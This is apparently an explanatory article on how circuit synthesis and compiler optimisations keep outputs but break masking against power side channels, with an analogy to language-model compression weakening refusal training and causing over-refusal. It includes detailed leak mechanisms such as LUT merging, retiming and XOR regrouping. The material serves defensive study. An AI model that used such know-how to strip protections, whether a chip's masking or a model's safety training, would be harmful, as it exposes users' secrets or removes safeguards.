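# When optimisation keeps function but removes masking, and what this implies for checking safety after model compression

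## What does masking protect, and what does an optimising tool promise to keep?

Masking protects cryptographic circuits and programs from an observer who measures the device while it works. The designer splits each secret value into random parts, called shares, and the device computes on the shares separately, so that no single value inside it reveals the secret. A synthesis tool (for circuits) or a compiler (for programs) usually produces the final gates or machine instructions from a higher-level description, and rewrites the design along the way to make it smaller or faster. Each rewriting step, called an optimising pass, counts as correct if the outputs stay the same, so a correct pass can still combine shares in a way that reveals the secret.

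In cryptography, an optimisation step can pass its own test and still remove a protection that the test does not cover. New cases still turn up. *Efficient and Implementation-Hardened RBLWE on Commodity Cortex-M Microcontrollers* (Javaid, Pasha and Siddiqi, 2026) reports that the widely used compiler GCC recombined masked shares inside a routine written to keep them apart. It is less clear whether compressing a language model can remove a protection in the same way. Developers train a model to decline harmful requests, then often shrink it to run on cheaper hardware, and commonly judge the smaller copy by how well it still handles ordinary tasks. Circuits are a useful comparison because both the protection and the tool's promise have exact definitions there.

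### Power consumption as a side channel

Cryptographic theory usually assumes that a device reveals nothing but its ciphertext. Ishai, Sahai and Wagner, in *Private Circuits*, call this the secrecy assumption, and real chips violate it. A side channel is a physical quantity, such as running time, electromagnetic radiation or power consumption, that carries information about a computation besides its intended output. In the late 1990s Kocher, Jaffe and Jun, in *Differential Power Analysis*, examined how to find secret keys from measurements of a chip's power consumption. In CMOS, the technology of ordinary chips, a wire draws a burst of power when its value changes from 0 to 1 or back, as Amiot, Meunier and colleagues explain in *aLEAKator* (2025). The chip's total power consumption at any instant therefore depends on the bits that are changing.

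A single power measurement is usually too noisy to reveal a key bit. Over thousands or millions of encryptions, the noise averages out, leaving any statistical dependence between the power and a value computed from the key. Masking changes the values on the wires so that the power, which still varies, correlates with random bits instead of the secret.

### Splitting a secret into shares

In first-order Boolean masking the device represents a secret bit s by two shares, s0 and s1, with

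s = s0 XOR s1.

The device draws s0 at random and sets s1 = s XOR s0. The pair (s0, s1) is equally likely to be (0,0) or (1,1) if s is 0, and equally likely to be (0,1) or (1,0) if s is 1. Each share is therefore 1 in half of all runs, whatever the secret, so an observer who sees only one share learns nothing about s, while an observer who sees both can XOR them to recover it.

The masking order d is the number of shares an observer may collect without learning anything about the masked value. Masking at order d uses d + 1 shares, of which d are random and the last is chosen so that the XOR of all the shares equals the value. Faust, Grosso and colleagues explain the benefit of using more shares in *Composable Masking Schemes in the Presence of Physical Defaults*. The number of measurements an attacker needs grows exponentially with the number of shares, while the resources the circuit needs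 grow only about quadratically. This benefit depends on two conditions: the measurements must be noisy enough, and each one must depend on a limited number of shares, ideally one. An optimising pass that brings two shares together on one wire violates the second condition.

A masked device has to compute on shares without ever reassembling the secret. For XOR this costs nothing extra. Given A = A0 XOR A1 and B = B0 XOR B1, the device computes

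C0 = A0 XOR B0 and C1 = A1 XOR B1,

and because the order of XORs does not matter, C0 XOR C1 equals A XOR B. No gate receives two shares of the same secret. Belleville, Couroussé and colleagues (2020), in *Maskara*, a compiler that applies masking automatically, state the general condition: an operation f works share by share if it is linear, meaning that f(a XOR b) = f(a) XOR f(b).

AND fails this condition. Multiplying out the shares gives four products:

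A AND B = A0B0 XOR A0B1 XOR A1B0 XOR A1B1.

Here A0B1 stands for A0 AND B1. The products A0B0 and A1B1 each use shares from one side of the split, but A0B1 and A1B0 combine shares from both sides, and leaving them out gives a wrong answer. Simply adding each of them to one side also fails. If the device computes A0B0 XOR A0B1 as the first output share, the result equals A0 AND (B0 XOR B1), which is A0 AND B. The wire carrying this share is always 0 when B is 0, and 1 in half of all runs when B is 1, so its average value reveals B, although neither B0 nor B1 does so alone.

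### The masked AND gate

The remedy is fresh randomness: a new random bit r, which the device draws for this one gate. Gross, Mangard and Korak, in *An Efficient Side-Channel Protected AES Implementation with Arbitrary Protection Order*, built the gate that has become a standard example. They assign every share to a domain, here 0 or 1, and let a value pass from one domain to the other only after XORing it with r. The scheme's name, domain-oriented masking, comes from this rule. For two shares the gate is

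C0 = A0B0 XOR [A0B1 XOR r]

C1 = [A1B0 XOR r] XOR A1B1

where square brackets mark a register, a memory cell that holds a value until the next tick of the clock. The gate works in three steps. It first calculates the four products. It then XORs r into the two cross products and stores the results in registers. After the clock tick it adds each stored value to the product that already belongs to its domain. Since r enters once on each side, it cancels when the two output shares come together.

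If A0 = 0, A1 = 1, B0 = 1 and B1 = 0, both secrets are 1, and the gate should produce shares of 1. The table shows what the wires carry for both possible values of r.

| Wire | r = 0 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A0B0 | 0 | 0 |
| A0B1 | 0 | 0 |
| A1B0 | 1 | 1 |
| A1B1 | 0 | 0 |
| [A0B1 XOR r] | 0 | 1 |
| [A1B0 XOR r] | 1 | 0 |
| C0 | 0 | 1 |
| C1 | 1 | 0 |
| C0 XOR C1 | 1 | 1 |

The output shares are 1 and 0 when r = 1, and 0 and 1 when r = 0, so the result is 1 in both cases. The random bit determines which share is 1 but doesn't affect the result. Someone who cared only about the result could delete r and both registers, and the gate would still compute AND, one clock cycle sooner.

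Masking requires a lot of extra hardware and randomness. A first-order masked AND gate uses four ANDs, four XORs, two registers and a random bit in place of one AND, and at order d the gate needs d(d + 1)/2 random bits. In the first-order version of the AES cipher that Gross and colleagues built, each use of the cipher's substitution table takes 18 fresh random bits, and one encryption takes 246 clock cycles. A masked design therefore contains a lot of hardware that an optimiser could try to remove.

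### Probes and glitches

Whether such a gate "leaks nothing" depends on what the observer can see. In the probing model, which Ishai and colleagues introduced, the observer may read up to d internal wires and must learn nothing about the secret. Equivalently, the joint distribution of any d wires must be the same for every value of the secret. At order 1, this means checking each wire separately. In the gate above, A0B1 is 1 in a quarter of all runs and C0 is 1 in half of them, whatever A and B are. The gate is secure only at first order, because an observer who reads both A0 and A1 can recover A.

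Ishai and colleagues also set two separate requirements for a transformation that protects a circuit. "Soundness" requires the new circuit to have the same input-output behaviour as the old one. "Privacy" requires that everything the observer sees can be imitated without access to any internal wire. Neither requirement implies the other. An ordinary unmasked AND gate is sound but has no privacy, because its input wires carry the secrets.

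A claim that a design is secure must also specify how much one probe can read. Amiot and colleagues give the example of a designer who masks all eight bits of a byte with the same random bit. Each bit on its own is uniformly random, so the design passes a check with one-bit probes. But an observer who sees the whole byte sees either the secret or its complement, which narrows the secret to two candidates out of 256.

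Signals in real circuits take time to travel, so the inputs of a gate may arrive at different moments and its output may change several times before it settles. These brief wrong values are called glitches, and they consume power like any other change. If the masked AND gate has no registers and r arrives late, while its wire still carries a 0 from before, the wire for C0 briefly carries A0B0 XOR A0B1. This equals A0 AND B, which r was meant to hide. When r arrives, the wire settles to a harmless value, so a check of settled values would find nothing wrong.

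Faust and colleagues account for this with glitch-extended probes. A glitch-extended probe on the output of a block of logic reads all of the block's inputs, on the pessimistic assumption that some order of arrival could expose any combination of them. They note that recombination this bad does happen in most cases in standard CMOS circuits. *Controller–Datapath Aware Verification of Masked Hardware Generated via High-Level Synthesis* (Sarma, Chaudhuri and Karfa, 2026) describes the probe as extending backwards until it meets a register. A register stops glitches because it takes in its value at the clock tick, after the logic feeding it has settled, and passes on only that value.

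This definition shows why the gate needs the registers marked by the brackets. Without registers, an extended probe on C0 reads A0, B0, B1 and r, and B0 XOR B1 is the secret B. With registers, the same probe reads A0, B0 and the stored value of A0B1 XOR r. The observer does not have r, so the stored value is a random bit to them, and they learn only one share of each secret. A probe in front of the register reads A0, B1 and r, which again includes only one share of each secret. The register does not change the function the gate computes, but the first-order protection depends on it.

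Besides glitches, the robust probing model of Faust and colleagues covers physical effects such as transitions, in which a probe on a memory cell reads two successive values, and coupling between neighbouring wires. Transitions matter a good deal for software because a processor reuses the same few registers for everything. If one share overwrites the other, the change in the register depends on both.

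### What synthesis and compilation keep

Hardware synthesis turns a description of a circuit, written in a language such as Verilog or VHDL, into a netlist, which lists the components and the wires between them. The components are logic gates on a custom chip and mostly lookup tables on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that its owner can reconfigure. A lookup table is a small memory that holds the output for each combination of inputs. Place-and-route then assigns each component to a physical location and connects the wiring. High-level synthesis starts from a program in C and generates the circuit description. The tools for these steps merge logic, reorder operations, share components and move registers to save area or time.

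Documentation for these tools specifies fairly precisely what such changes preserve. Retiming, for example, moves registers through a circuit to shorten the slowest stretch of logic between two of them, which limits the clock speed. MathWorks' *Distributed Pipelining* describes this as shortening the path "while preserving functional behavior", and Intel's *Prevent Register Optimizations* describes logic moving across registers while the overall logic of the component stays the same. In hardware, the guarantee normally covers timing in clock cycles as well, because the surrounding circuit reads each output in a particular cycle. The tool is free to change what passes along the internal wires between one cycle and the next.

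For software, the corresponding promise is part of the language standard. *General principles*, a chapter of a draft of the C++17 standard, requires a compiled program to show the same observable behaviour as the source program would on an idealised machine. Observable behaviour consists of what the program writes to files, its exchanges with interactive devices, and its accesses to variables that the programmer has marked as volatile. It does not include ordinary intermediate values, so a compiler may compute them in a different order, combine them or drop them. Nor does it include power consumption. It also excludes running time, which makes this promise narrower than the one for hardware.

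Functional equivalence means that two circuits or programs give the same outputs for every permitted input, and this is what the tools aim for. Property preservation means that some stated property of the original, such as keeping a secret from a first-order observer, still holds after the transformation. A tool can achieve the first without the second when the property concerns something other than outputs. Belleville and colleagues write that standard compilers target only functional properties and are therefore likely to alter or break countermeasures. Sarma and colleagues say much the same of high-level synthesis, which aims at a correct and efficient circuit and was not developed with security in mind. This is not a bug in the tools, because the source code contains no requirement that s0 and s1 stay apart. The resulting circuit can still leak. In *Security Aspects of Masking on FPGAs*,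 Gigerl, Pretterhofer and Mangard measured a leak in this same AND gate after the tool had merged two of its lookup tables.

### Refusal training and compression

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. At that stage it continues a harmful request much as it continues anything else. Developers then train it on example conversations in which harmful requests are refused. This training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make such refusals more likely. Usually, people or other models then compare alternative replies, and further training makes the preferred ones more likely. A refusal should be preferred when the request is dangerous but not when it is innocent.

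The resulting behaviour is stored in the same weights as the model's grammar and arithmetic. Some services put separate filters around a model, but the trained tendency to refuse has no separate component that an engineer could mark as "do not touch". The usual measure of this tendency is the refusal rate, the share of a stated set of prompts that the model declines to answer. A high rate is good only on prompts the model should refuse. Declining harmless requests is called over-refusal, and it typically happens when the wording is alarming, as in a question about how to kill a frozen program.

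Compression reduces the memory or computation a finished model needs. Quantisation does this by storing each weight with fewer bits. A 4-bit number can take 16 values, so if the permitted values lie 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.437 becomes 0.4. In practice each small group of weights has its own spacing. A model with 7 billion weights needs 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 3.5 at 4 bits, plus a little to store the spacings. That saving can be enough to fit the model on a laptop. The rounding changes every weight slightly, and this changes nearly every output probability.

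Pruning removes individual weights, neurons or whole layers. The simplest rule deletes the weights closest to zero, and more careful rules run sample text through the model to estimate how much each part contributes. Distillation leaves the original model (the teacher) unchanged and trains a smaller one (the student) on the teacher's outputs. The student may learn from the teacher's written answers or from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token. Either way, the student has its own weights and can learn only from what the teacher does on the prompts the developer chooses.

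None of these methods promises as much as a synthesis tool, whose netlist has to agree with the design on every permitted input. Developers expect a build, one particular compressed copy, to differ slightly from the original almost everywhere, and they accept it if a quality metric such as accuracy on test questions barely falls. The protection differs too, because a refusal is an output. Comparing the original and the build on enough harmful prompts would show that refusals had disappeared, whereas even a complete comparison of outputs would not show that two shares had met on a wire. In both cases, though, the acceptance test measures something other than the protection. Whether a model's protection survives compression is therefore an empirical question, and the early evidence is mixed. *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that quantisation can weaken or strengthen the tendency to refuse, and *Measurement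 Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) reports that small models quantised to 4 bits refused harmless prompts more often in some cases and less often in others.

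## How can hardware synthesis remove masking while the circuit still computes correctly?

The clearest measurements come from FPGAs. Gigerl and colleagues used a formal verifier to confirm that two masked AND gates, with registers wherever they were needed, were secure even when glitches occur. They then put each design through one of Xilinx's standard tool chains and measured the resulting circuits' power consumption. Both circuits still computed the right function but leaked. Earlier studies had found leaks in masked FPGA designs that had no registers to stop glitches, but these designs had the registers in their source code, and the tools' optimisations undid their effect.

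### What a lookup table is

An FPGA has no ready-made AND or XOR gates for the tool to wire together. Its logic consists mostly of identical lookup tables. A table with n inputs stores 2^n bits, and the inputs act as an address that selects one of them as the output. Three inputs need eight stored bits, which is enough for any function of three bits. For (A0 AND B1) XOR r, one of the two protected cross products in the masked AND gate, the table holds these bits:

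| A0 | B1 | r | Stored bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A more complicated function of the same three bits would take up the same area. An FPGA tool therefore saves area largely by packing more logic into fewer lookup tables.

On the chips in these experiments, every physical table has six inputs and two outputs. It contains two five-input tables and a multiplexer, a switch that passes on one of several signals. If the tool holds the sixth input at 1, each five-input table drives its own output, so the two can compute different functions of the same five inputs. Both receive all five inputs, even if one uses only three.

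### Merging two tables into one

Gigerl and colleagues first synthesised a two-share, domain-oriented AND gate, using Vivado 2022.2 at its default settings. The result was as intended. One three-input lookup table computes A0B1 XOR r, another computes A1B0 XOR r, and each feeds a register. Neither table receives both shares of A or both shares of B.

The next step, place-and-route, assigns these tables to physical ones. A three-input table on its own would leave much of a physical table unused. The two cross products share the random bit r, so together they have only five different inputs (A0, A1, B0, B1 and r), which is exactly as many as one physical table can take. Vivado therefore merged the two tables. Xilinx calls this optimisation LUT (lookup table) combining. It saves area and can shorten the slowest path through the circuit.

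The register still stores the correct value. The half of the table that computes A0B1 XOR r holds the same bit whatever A1 and B0 are, so its output is the same as before once all inputs have settled. While the inputs are still arriving, though, the output may depend on any of the five, including both shares of A. Which combinations appear depends on the order of arrival and on the table's internal structure, which is unknown. Gigerl and colleagues therefore base their formal analysis on the worst-case, glitch-extended probe, which here reads all five inputs. Only measurement can show whether a real chip comes close enough to this worst case to matter.

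They measured on a board with an Artix-7 FPGA, running the design at about 1.56 MHz and recording its power 800 times per clock cycle. One such recording of a run is a trace. They collected two sets of traces. In the fixed set, A and B were 0 in every run, but the device drew new shares for them each time. In the random set, A and B varied as well. If the masking works, the individual shares are equally random in both sets, and the average power at any instant should be the same. Welch's t-test compares the two averages:

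t = (m1 − m2) / √(s1²/n1 + s2²/n2)

Here m1 and m2 are the mean power in the two sets at one instant, s1² and s2² are the variances, and n1 and n2 are the numbers of traces. By convention, a value of t above 4.5 or below −4.5 counts as evidence of leakage. At that level one can reject the hypothesis of equal means with more than 99.999% confidence.

With combining switched off, t stayed within the limits over 6 million traces, but it clearly exceeded them with combining switched on. The recording covered four clock cycles, and the merged table operated in the third. The two versions came from the same source code and differed in one tool setting, so the comparison isolates the cause well.

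A t-test detects that the power depends on the secret inputs but does not recover them, and an attack might need more or fewer traces than the test. For a leak of constant size, t grows with the square root of the number of traces, so a leak that gives t = 2 after 300,000 traces would give about t = 9 after 6 million. The flat curve with combining off therefore means that 6 million traces revealed no leak, but one too small to detect with that many traces could still exist.

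A designer would have trouble finding this leak by inspection. The source code is sound, and the netlist after synthesis still shows two separate tables. The merged table appears only after place-and-route, when designers normally look at timing and wiring. Someone could still spot the merged table in a gate with a handful of tables, but Gigerl and colleagues consider this infeasible in larger designs.

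Combining can also happen earlier, during synthesis, especially in designs that use multiplexers to reuse the same logic. Gigerl and colleagues give the example of Shahverdi, Taha and Eisenbarth's very small implementation of the cipher Simon. It splits each value into three shares but contains only one copy of the logic that processes them, and feeds that copy a different set of shares in each clock cycle. On an FPGA, a single lookup table can take both the shares and the select signals as inputs and do the selecting. If a select signal glitches, the table's output may briefly depend on several shares at once. On a custom chip, the multiplexers remain separate components that each take at most one share, which makes the same leak harder to observe.

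### Moving a register

The second experiment used a gate with stronger protection. It was a second-order AND gate following the construction of Ishai, Sahai and Wagner, with three shares per value. Gigerl and colleagues looked at the part that computes the output share C1. With square brackets for registers again, this part works in three steps:

1. reg1 = [r0 XOR A0B1] and reg2 = [A1B0]
2. reg3 = [reg1 XOR reg2]
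3. C1 = reg3 XOR A1B1 XOR r2

The bits r0 and r2 are fresh randomness. XORing r0 into A0B1 is called refreshing. The register reg1 ensures that refreshing finishes before A0B1 is combined with A1B0, so the value leaving reg1 is already random when the second step begins.

This time ISE 14.7, with retiming on, moved reg1 and reg2 forward past the XOR of the second step. Storing two bits and then XORing them gives the same result as XORing them first and storing the outcome, so the correct bit still reaches reg3 in the correct clock cycle. But after the move no register separated the three tables for r0 XOR A0B1, for A1B0 and for their XOR, so the tool merged them into a single table with five inputs. The two moved registers would then have held the same bit, so the tool merged them too. This part of the circuit shrank from four tables to two and from three registers to two.

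As a result, the refreshing and the meeting of shares happen in the same table at the same time. If r0 arrives later than the other inputs, while its wire still carries a 0, the table's output is briefly

A0B1 XOR A1B0,

which depends on two shares of A and two shares of B with no fresh randomness to cover them. The merging of tables makes the circuit smaller but is not essential to the leak. Gigerl and colleagues point out that the leak would remain with combining disabled, because a glitch can also travel through three separate tables if no register stands between them.

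After retiming, an observer with one probe on the new table may see both A0 and A1. These two shares don't determine the secret without the third, A2. But the gate was supposed to withstand two probes, and the second can read A2.

The measurement was narrower than this argument, covering only the part that computes C1 and testing it for first-order leakage. Gigerl and colleagues reason that the computation of each output share must be first-order secure on its own for the whole gate to be second-order secure. Over 30 million traces, t stayed within 4.5 without retiming and exceeded it with retiming. In a full three-share split, A0 and A1 together are random whatever A is, so a first-order test of this part should detect leakage only if the two shares fed into it together encode the secret, as in a two-share design. The experiment is therefore good evidence that retiming makes shares combine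 on a real chip, but it did not measure how much the complete three-share gate leaks.

### The verifier examined a different netlist

Both designs had already passed a formal check. The verifier, Coco, analyses netlists of simple logic gates, so Gigerl and colleagues first used the open-source tool Yosys to turn the source code into gates for a custom chip. The resulting netlists kept the registers where the designer had put them and had no lookup tables to merge. Coco classified them as secure at the intended order, even with glitches, and nothing in the experiments suggests that this result was wrong.

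Coco missed the retiming leak because the netlist it analysed was not the one on the FPGA and did not contain the moved registers. Both netlists came from the same source code and computed the same function, but their wires differed, and masking depends on the wires. The existing verifiers all required gates with two inputs and one output, so they could not process an FPGA netlist. Gigerl and colleagues then built their own tool, FENIX, to verify FPGA netlists.

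Choosing the right tool chain would not have been enough for the first design. Checking Vivado's netlist after synthesis would still have shown two separate tables, each with one share of A and one share of B. The verifier has to examine the netlist produced by place-and-route, because that netlist determines how the chip is configured.

### A gate that depends on the order of its XORs

A different masked AND gate, which Elena Trichina proposed in 2003, broke in the custom-chip flow and survived, up to a point, on the FPGA. It uses no registers. It starts from a random bit and adds the four products one at a time:

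C0 = (((r XOR A0B0) XOR A0B1) XOR A1B0) XOR A1B1

C1 = r

Every partial result includes r, so every wire along the chain is random. The order of the XORs does not affect the final result, so a synthesis tool may regroup them to shorten the chain. If it computes A0B0 XOR A0B1 first and adds r later, one wire carries A0 AND B, the same leak that appears if a designer leaves out the fresh randomness. This leak does not require a glitch, because the wire settles at this value.

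Gigerl and colleagues report that in the custom-chip flow, the older verifier REBECCA had rejected the Trichina gate even in a check that ignores glitches, because the synthesis tool had reordered the gates. On an FPGA, the Trichina gate passed the equivalent check. It has only five inputs (A0, A1, B0, B1 and r), so the tool put the whole chain into one lookup table, which leaves little to reorder. Merging therefore preserved some of the Trichina gate's protection, although it had destroyed that of the domain-oriented gate.

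The FPGA version also fails once glitches are taken into account, because one lookup table receives every share and no register delays any of them. *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* (2021) measured how much this matters in practice. It describes an FPGA accelerator that uses masking to keep a neural network's weights secret, with masked adders built from Trichina gates. In the normal version, every stage of the gate ends in a register. The researchers ran 32 copies of this gate in parallel to amplify the signal and found no first-order leakage in 500,000 traces. They did find second-order leakage, as expected of a two-share design, which confirmed that the equipment was sensitive enough.

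They then put each gate into a single five-input table to test what protection the registers had provided. This cut the number of registers by a factor of 3 and lookup tables by a factor of 2.7, but an adder built this way began to leak at about 270,000 traces. The researchers attribute the leak to inputs arriving at the table at different times. They packed the tables deliberately and knew the risk, but a tool that optimises for area could do the same to save space without measuring leakage.

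### The study for the German security agency

These experiments concern single gates. In November 2024 BSI, Germany's federal office for information security, published a broader study of the problem in custom chips, which it had commissioned from the research institute Fraunhofer AISEC. *Security Evaluation of Hardware Design Synthesis* examines front-end synthesis, the step that produces the netlist, and concludes from several case studies that this step can weaken countermeasures against physical attacks or make them useless.

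Fraunhofer AISEC describes retiming as a potentially fatal change for masked circuits and shows in a case study how it can make a masked AES S-box leak. The S-box is the circuit for the cipher's substitution table and the hardest part of AES to mask. The mechanism is the same as in the ISE experiment, but this circuit is used in real products. The analysis uses the robust probing model and open-source verification tools, which can find such effects without laboratory measurements.

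Other case studies examine parts of OpenTitan, an open-source design for a root of trust, which is a security chip that the rest of a device relies on to check, for example, that its software is genuine. OpenTitan is a demanding test because it contains many countermeasures, which its community verifies continuously. BSI reports that security problems can still occur if whoever synthesises the design does not choose the optimisation settings carefully.

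The study also covers redundancy, a common defence against fault attacks. In a fault attack, someone deliberately disturbs the chip, for instance with a laser pulse or a brief disruption of the supply voltage, so that it computes a wrong value. With redundancy, the circuit computes the value twice and raises an alarm if the two copies differ. They never differ in undisturbed operation, so the second copy and the comparison do not affect the outputs, and a pass that removes redundant logic can delete them and still satisfy functional equivalence. The same reasoning applies to masking. *PoSyn* (2025), which proposes a synthesis method that takes power leakage into account, warns that tools may remove seemingly redundant logic and with it some or all of the protection from masking.

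Fraunhofer AISEC tested redundancy by counting how many bit errors a protected module still detected after synthesis. The institute varied the optimisation strategy, the library of standard gates and the target frequency (the clock speed the designer sets for the tool to reach). Protection fell sharply as the target frequency rose, though the institute gives no figure for the drop in its account of the study.

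Fraunhofer AISEC considers parallel logic a likely cause, but adds that with commercial tools it is difficult to trace an effect back to a particular optimisation step. To reach a higher frequency, a tool has to shorten the slowest path and relieve gates whose output drives many others, because a heavily loaded gate switches slowly. It can do both by duplicating logic. If the comparison then reads one duplicate and the rest of the circuit reads another, a fault in the second could go unnoticed.

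The finding on frequency is useful because nobody had switched on a dangerous option. Every chip project has a target frequency as an ordinary performance requirement. The study found that the same source description can produce chips that differ in resilience, depending on synthesis, and Fraunhofer AISEC concludes that the source description alone is not enough to judge how secure a chip is.

### How far default settings matter

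Lookup-table combining was on by default in the Vivado experiment, so a designer who changed nothing would have got the leaking gate. The reported defaults for retiming differ. Gigerl and colleagues write that ISE 14.7 enables it by default, while *Influence of Synthesis Parameters on Vulnerability to Side-Channel Attacks*, by Balihar and Novotný, lists the same ISE option, there called Register Balancing, as off by default. Neither work explains the difference, so anyone who depends on the setting would need to check it for their tool version and chip.

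Balihar and Novotný tested how such settings affect a complete cipher. They used an AES design with three countermeasures, including Boolean masking, on a Spartan-6 FPGA, and varied three options in ISE. Keep Hierarchy stops the tool from merging logic across the boundaries between the designer's modules. Register Balancing allows retiming. Allow Logical Optimizations Across Hierarchy cancels Keep Hierarchy in a later step of the flow. All three are off by default. They recorded 1 million traces for each of the eight combinations, which took about twelve days in total, and noted the highest value of t during the encryption and over the whole recording.

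| Keep Hierarchy | Register Balancing | Optimisation across hierarchy | Highest t during encryption | Highest t in whole recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | off | 4.7 | 12.3 |
| off | off | on | 5.8 | 9.0 |
| off | on | off | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| off | on | on | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| on | off | off | 3.8 | 6.8 |
| on | off | on | 3.3 | 23.0 |
| on | on | off | 2.3 | 23.2 |
| on | on | on | 3.8 | 8.4 |

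During encryption, the peak exceeds the threshold of 4.5 in all four combinations with Keep Hierarchy off and stays below it in all four with Keep Hierarchy on. With Keep Hierarchy off, the third option has nothing to cancel, so the first two rows describe the same circuit, and so do the next two. The peaks within each pair still differ by more than 1 because of measurement noise. The 4.7 in the all-defaults row is therefore too close to the threshold to mean much by itself, although the second measurement of the same circuit gave 5.8. Retiming had a much larger effect than this noise when Keep Hierarchy was off, raising the peak from about 5 to about 10. With Keep Hierarchy on, it made no clear difference, perhaps because the module boundaries also limited where registers could go.

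In the last column, however, no combination stays below 4.5 for the whole recording, in several cases because of a spike after the encryption has finished. Their colleague Jan Brejník had earlier measured 300,000 traces per version and also found high peaks for the combination in the seventh row, which has the lowest peak during encryption in the table. The ranking of individual combinations is therefore uncertain, and the benefit of keeping the hierarchy is the firmest result.

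The optimisations save area and time. With the other two options off, keeping the hierarchy took 10,124 lookup tables, about a fifth more than the 8,391 needed without it. Retiming with the hierarchy off cut the shortest possible clock period from 21.5 to 19.7 nanoseconds, allowing a clock about 9% faster, but it also roughly doubled the leakage peak. An engineer who is short of space or speed therefore has a reason to choose the settings that do the most harm, and the tool's area and timing reports will show the savings but not the leakage.

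Some projects now treat such settings as part of the design. In OpenTitan, the engineer Pirmin Vogel reworked the masked AES S-boxes for FPGA synthesis and added source-code attributes that tell Vivado how to handle particular pieces of logic. Vogel, in *[aes] Rework masked Canright S-Box implementations for FPGA synthesis*, the note accompanying the change, warns that other synthesis tools need separate instructions to translate these attributes. The same source files can therefore produce a protected S-box with one vendor's tool and an unprotected one with another's.

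## How do software compilers undo the same kind of protection?

A masked program does the same arithmetic as a masked circuit, one instruction at a time. Its intermediate values pass through the processor's registers and stay there for at least a clock cycle, so a badly ordered calculation can leak without any glitch. The compiler decides which intermediate values the program computes and which register holds each one, and either decision can bring two shares together.

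### Regrouping an XOR

Compilers regroup XORs, as the synthesis tool did in the Trichina gate, to shorten a calculation or to reuse part of it. Compiler writers call this reassociation. The masked AND gate of Ishai, Sahai and Wagner depends on the grouping too. With two shares per secret, it computes

C0 = A0B0 XOR r

C1 = ((r XOR A0B1) XOR A1B0) XOR A1B1.

The inner parentheses matter because r must mask the first cross product before the second is XORed with it. A compiler may instead compute r XOR (A0B1 XOR A1B0). This gives the same result, but it produces the intermediate value A0B1 XOR A1B0 without r. The table gives this value for each pair of secrets and each way of splitting them.

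| A | B | A0 = 0, B0 = 0 | A0 = 0, B0 = 1 | A0 = 1, B0 = 0 | A0 = 1, B0 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The value is 0 in every run when both secrets are 0, and 1 in half of all runs for any other pair of secrets. An observer who reads only this value over many runs can therefore tell whether A and B are both 0. In the prescribed order, the corresponding value is r XOR A0B1, which is 1 in half of all runs whatever the secrets are.

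Compilers can also factor an expression. A0B0 XOR A0B1 equals A0 AND (B0 XOR B1), which takes two operations instead of three but computes B0 XOR B1, which is the secret B. Javaid and colleagues found this kind of change when they inspected the machine code of their encryption software for small microcontrollers, where one instruction computed B0 XOR B1. They had marked the C function "noinline", which stops GCC from merging the function into the code that calls it but not from rewriting the function itself. They replaced the function with hand-written assembly that keeps the four products in separate registers.

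### A random bit in the wrong place

High-level synthesis tools start from C code, so they inherit the habits of C compilers. The open-source tool Bambu, for example, uses LLVM, the compiler framework behind the C compiler Clang. Sarma, Thakur and Karfa (2024), in *MaskedHLS*, gave Bambu a domain-oriented AND gate whose source code computes

C0 = (A0B1 XOR r) XOR A0B0.

LLVM changed this to

C0 = (A0B0 XOR r) XOR A0B1,

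so r now covered the inner product A0B0 instead of the cross product A0B1. Sadhukhan and colleagues had noticed such regrouping in Bambu in 2021 and had used a directive in the source code to prevent it. In Bambu 0.9.6, the same directive did not help.

Vivado HLS, Xilinx's tool for the same job, produced the same expression in a different way. Its expression balancing turns a long chain of operations into a tree with shorter branches, which reduces the delay. According to *MaskedHLS*, balancing is on by default for integers and off for floating-point numbers, and a directive can turn it off. Sarma and colleagues (2026) say that balancing cannot be avoided for certain data types, but their example code contains the directive that disables it.

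Sarma and colleagues consider the rewritten gate insecure, but it appears secure in the basic probing model because no single settled value depends statistically on a secret. Whatever A and B are, A0B0 and A0B1 each equal 1 in a quarter of runs, and A0B0 XOR r and C0 each equal 1 in half of runs.

When glitches are taken into account, the gate can leak if the register stays on the cross product, where domain-oriented masking puts it, while r has moved away. A glitch-extended probe on C0 then reads the stored A0B1 together with A0, B0 and r. Whenever A0 is 1, the stored value equals B1, so the observer has both shares of B. If the register moves along with r, the same probe reads only A0, B1 and a value that r makes random, and the single gate remains secure at first order. Whether the gate leaks therefore depends on where the later steps of synthesis put the registers.

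In their 2026 paper, Sarma and colleagues look for the leak in two masked AND gates, where the second gate takes the output of the first. They switched on expression balancing in Vitis HLS 2022.2 and checked the circuit step by step with the verifier REBECCA. The first gate passed, but the second failed both with and without glitches. The failure without glitches is puzzling, because the formula they give for the second gate has the same form as the one above, and by the same calculation each of its settled values is independent of the secrets. REBECCA can raise false alarms, because by design it overestimates how far a value may depend on the inputs. The paper's simulated power traces cover the versions that passed, so they can't show whether this failure was a false alarm. The tools clearly move r, but how badly this particular circuit leaks is much less clear.

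The order of XORs also matters when a program replaces an old mask with a new one. Suppose a register holds k XOR m, where k is a secret key and m its mask, and the program must change this to k XOR n, where n is the new mask. The safe order adds n first, then removes m, so that at least one mask always covers k. Vu, Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Secure Optimization Through Opaque Observations*, relay a report of a compiler that computed n XOR m first, then XORed the result with the masked key. They write that this defeats the countermeasure, but n XOR m is random and the final value is k XOR n, so neither depends on k alone. The dangerous order removes m first, which leaves the bare key in a register until n is added.

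C allows all of these orders. Vu and colleagues explain that even parentheses in the source do not force the compiler to use a particular order, at any optimisation level. Placing them correctly therefore does not guarantee a safe order.

### Two shares in one register

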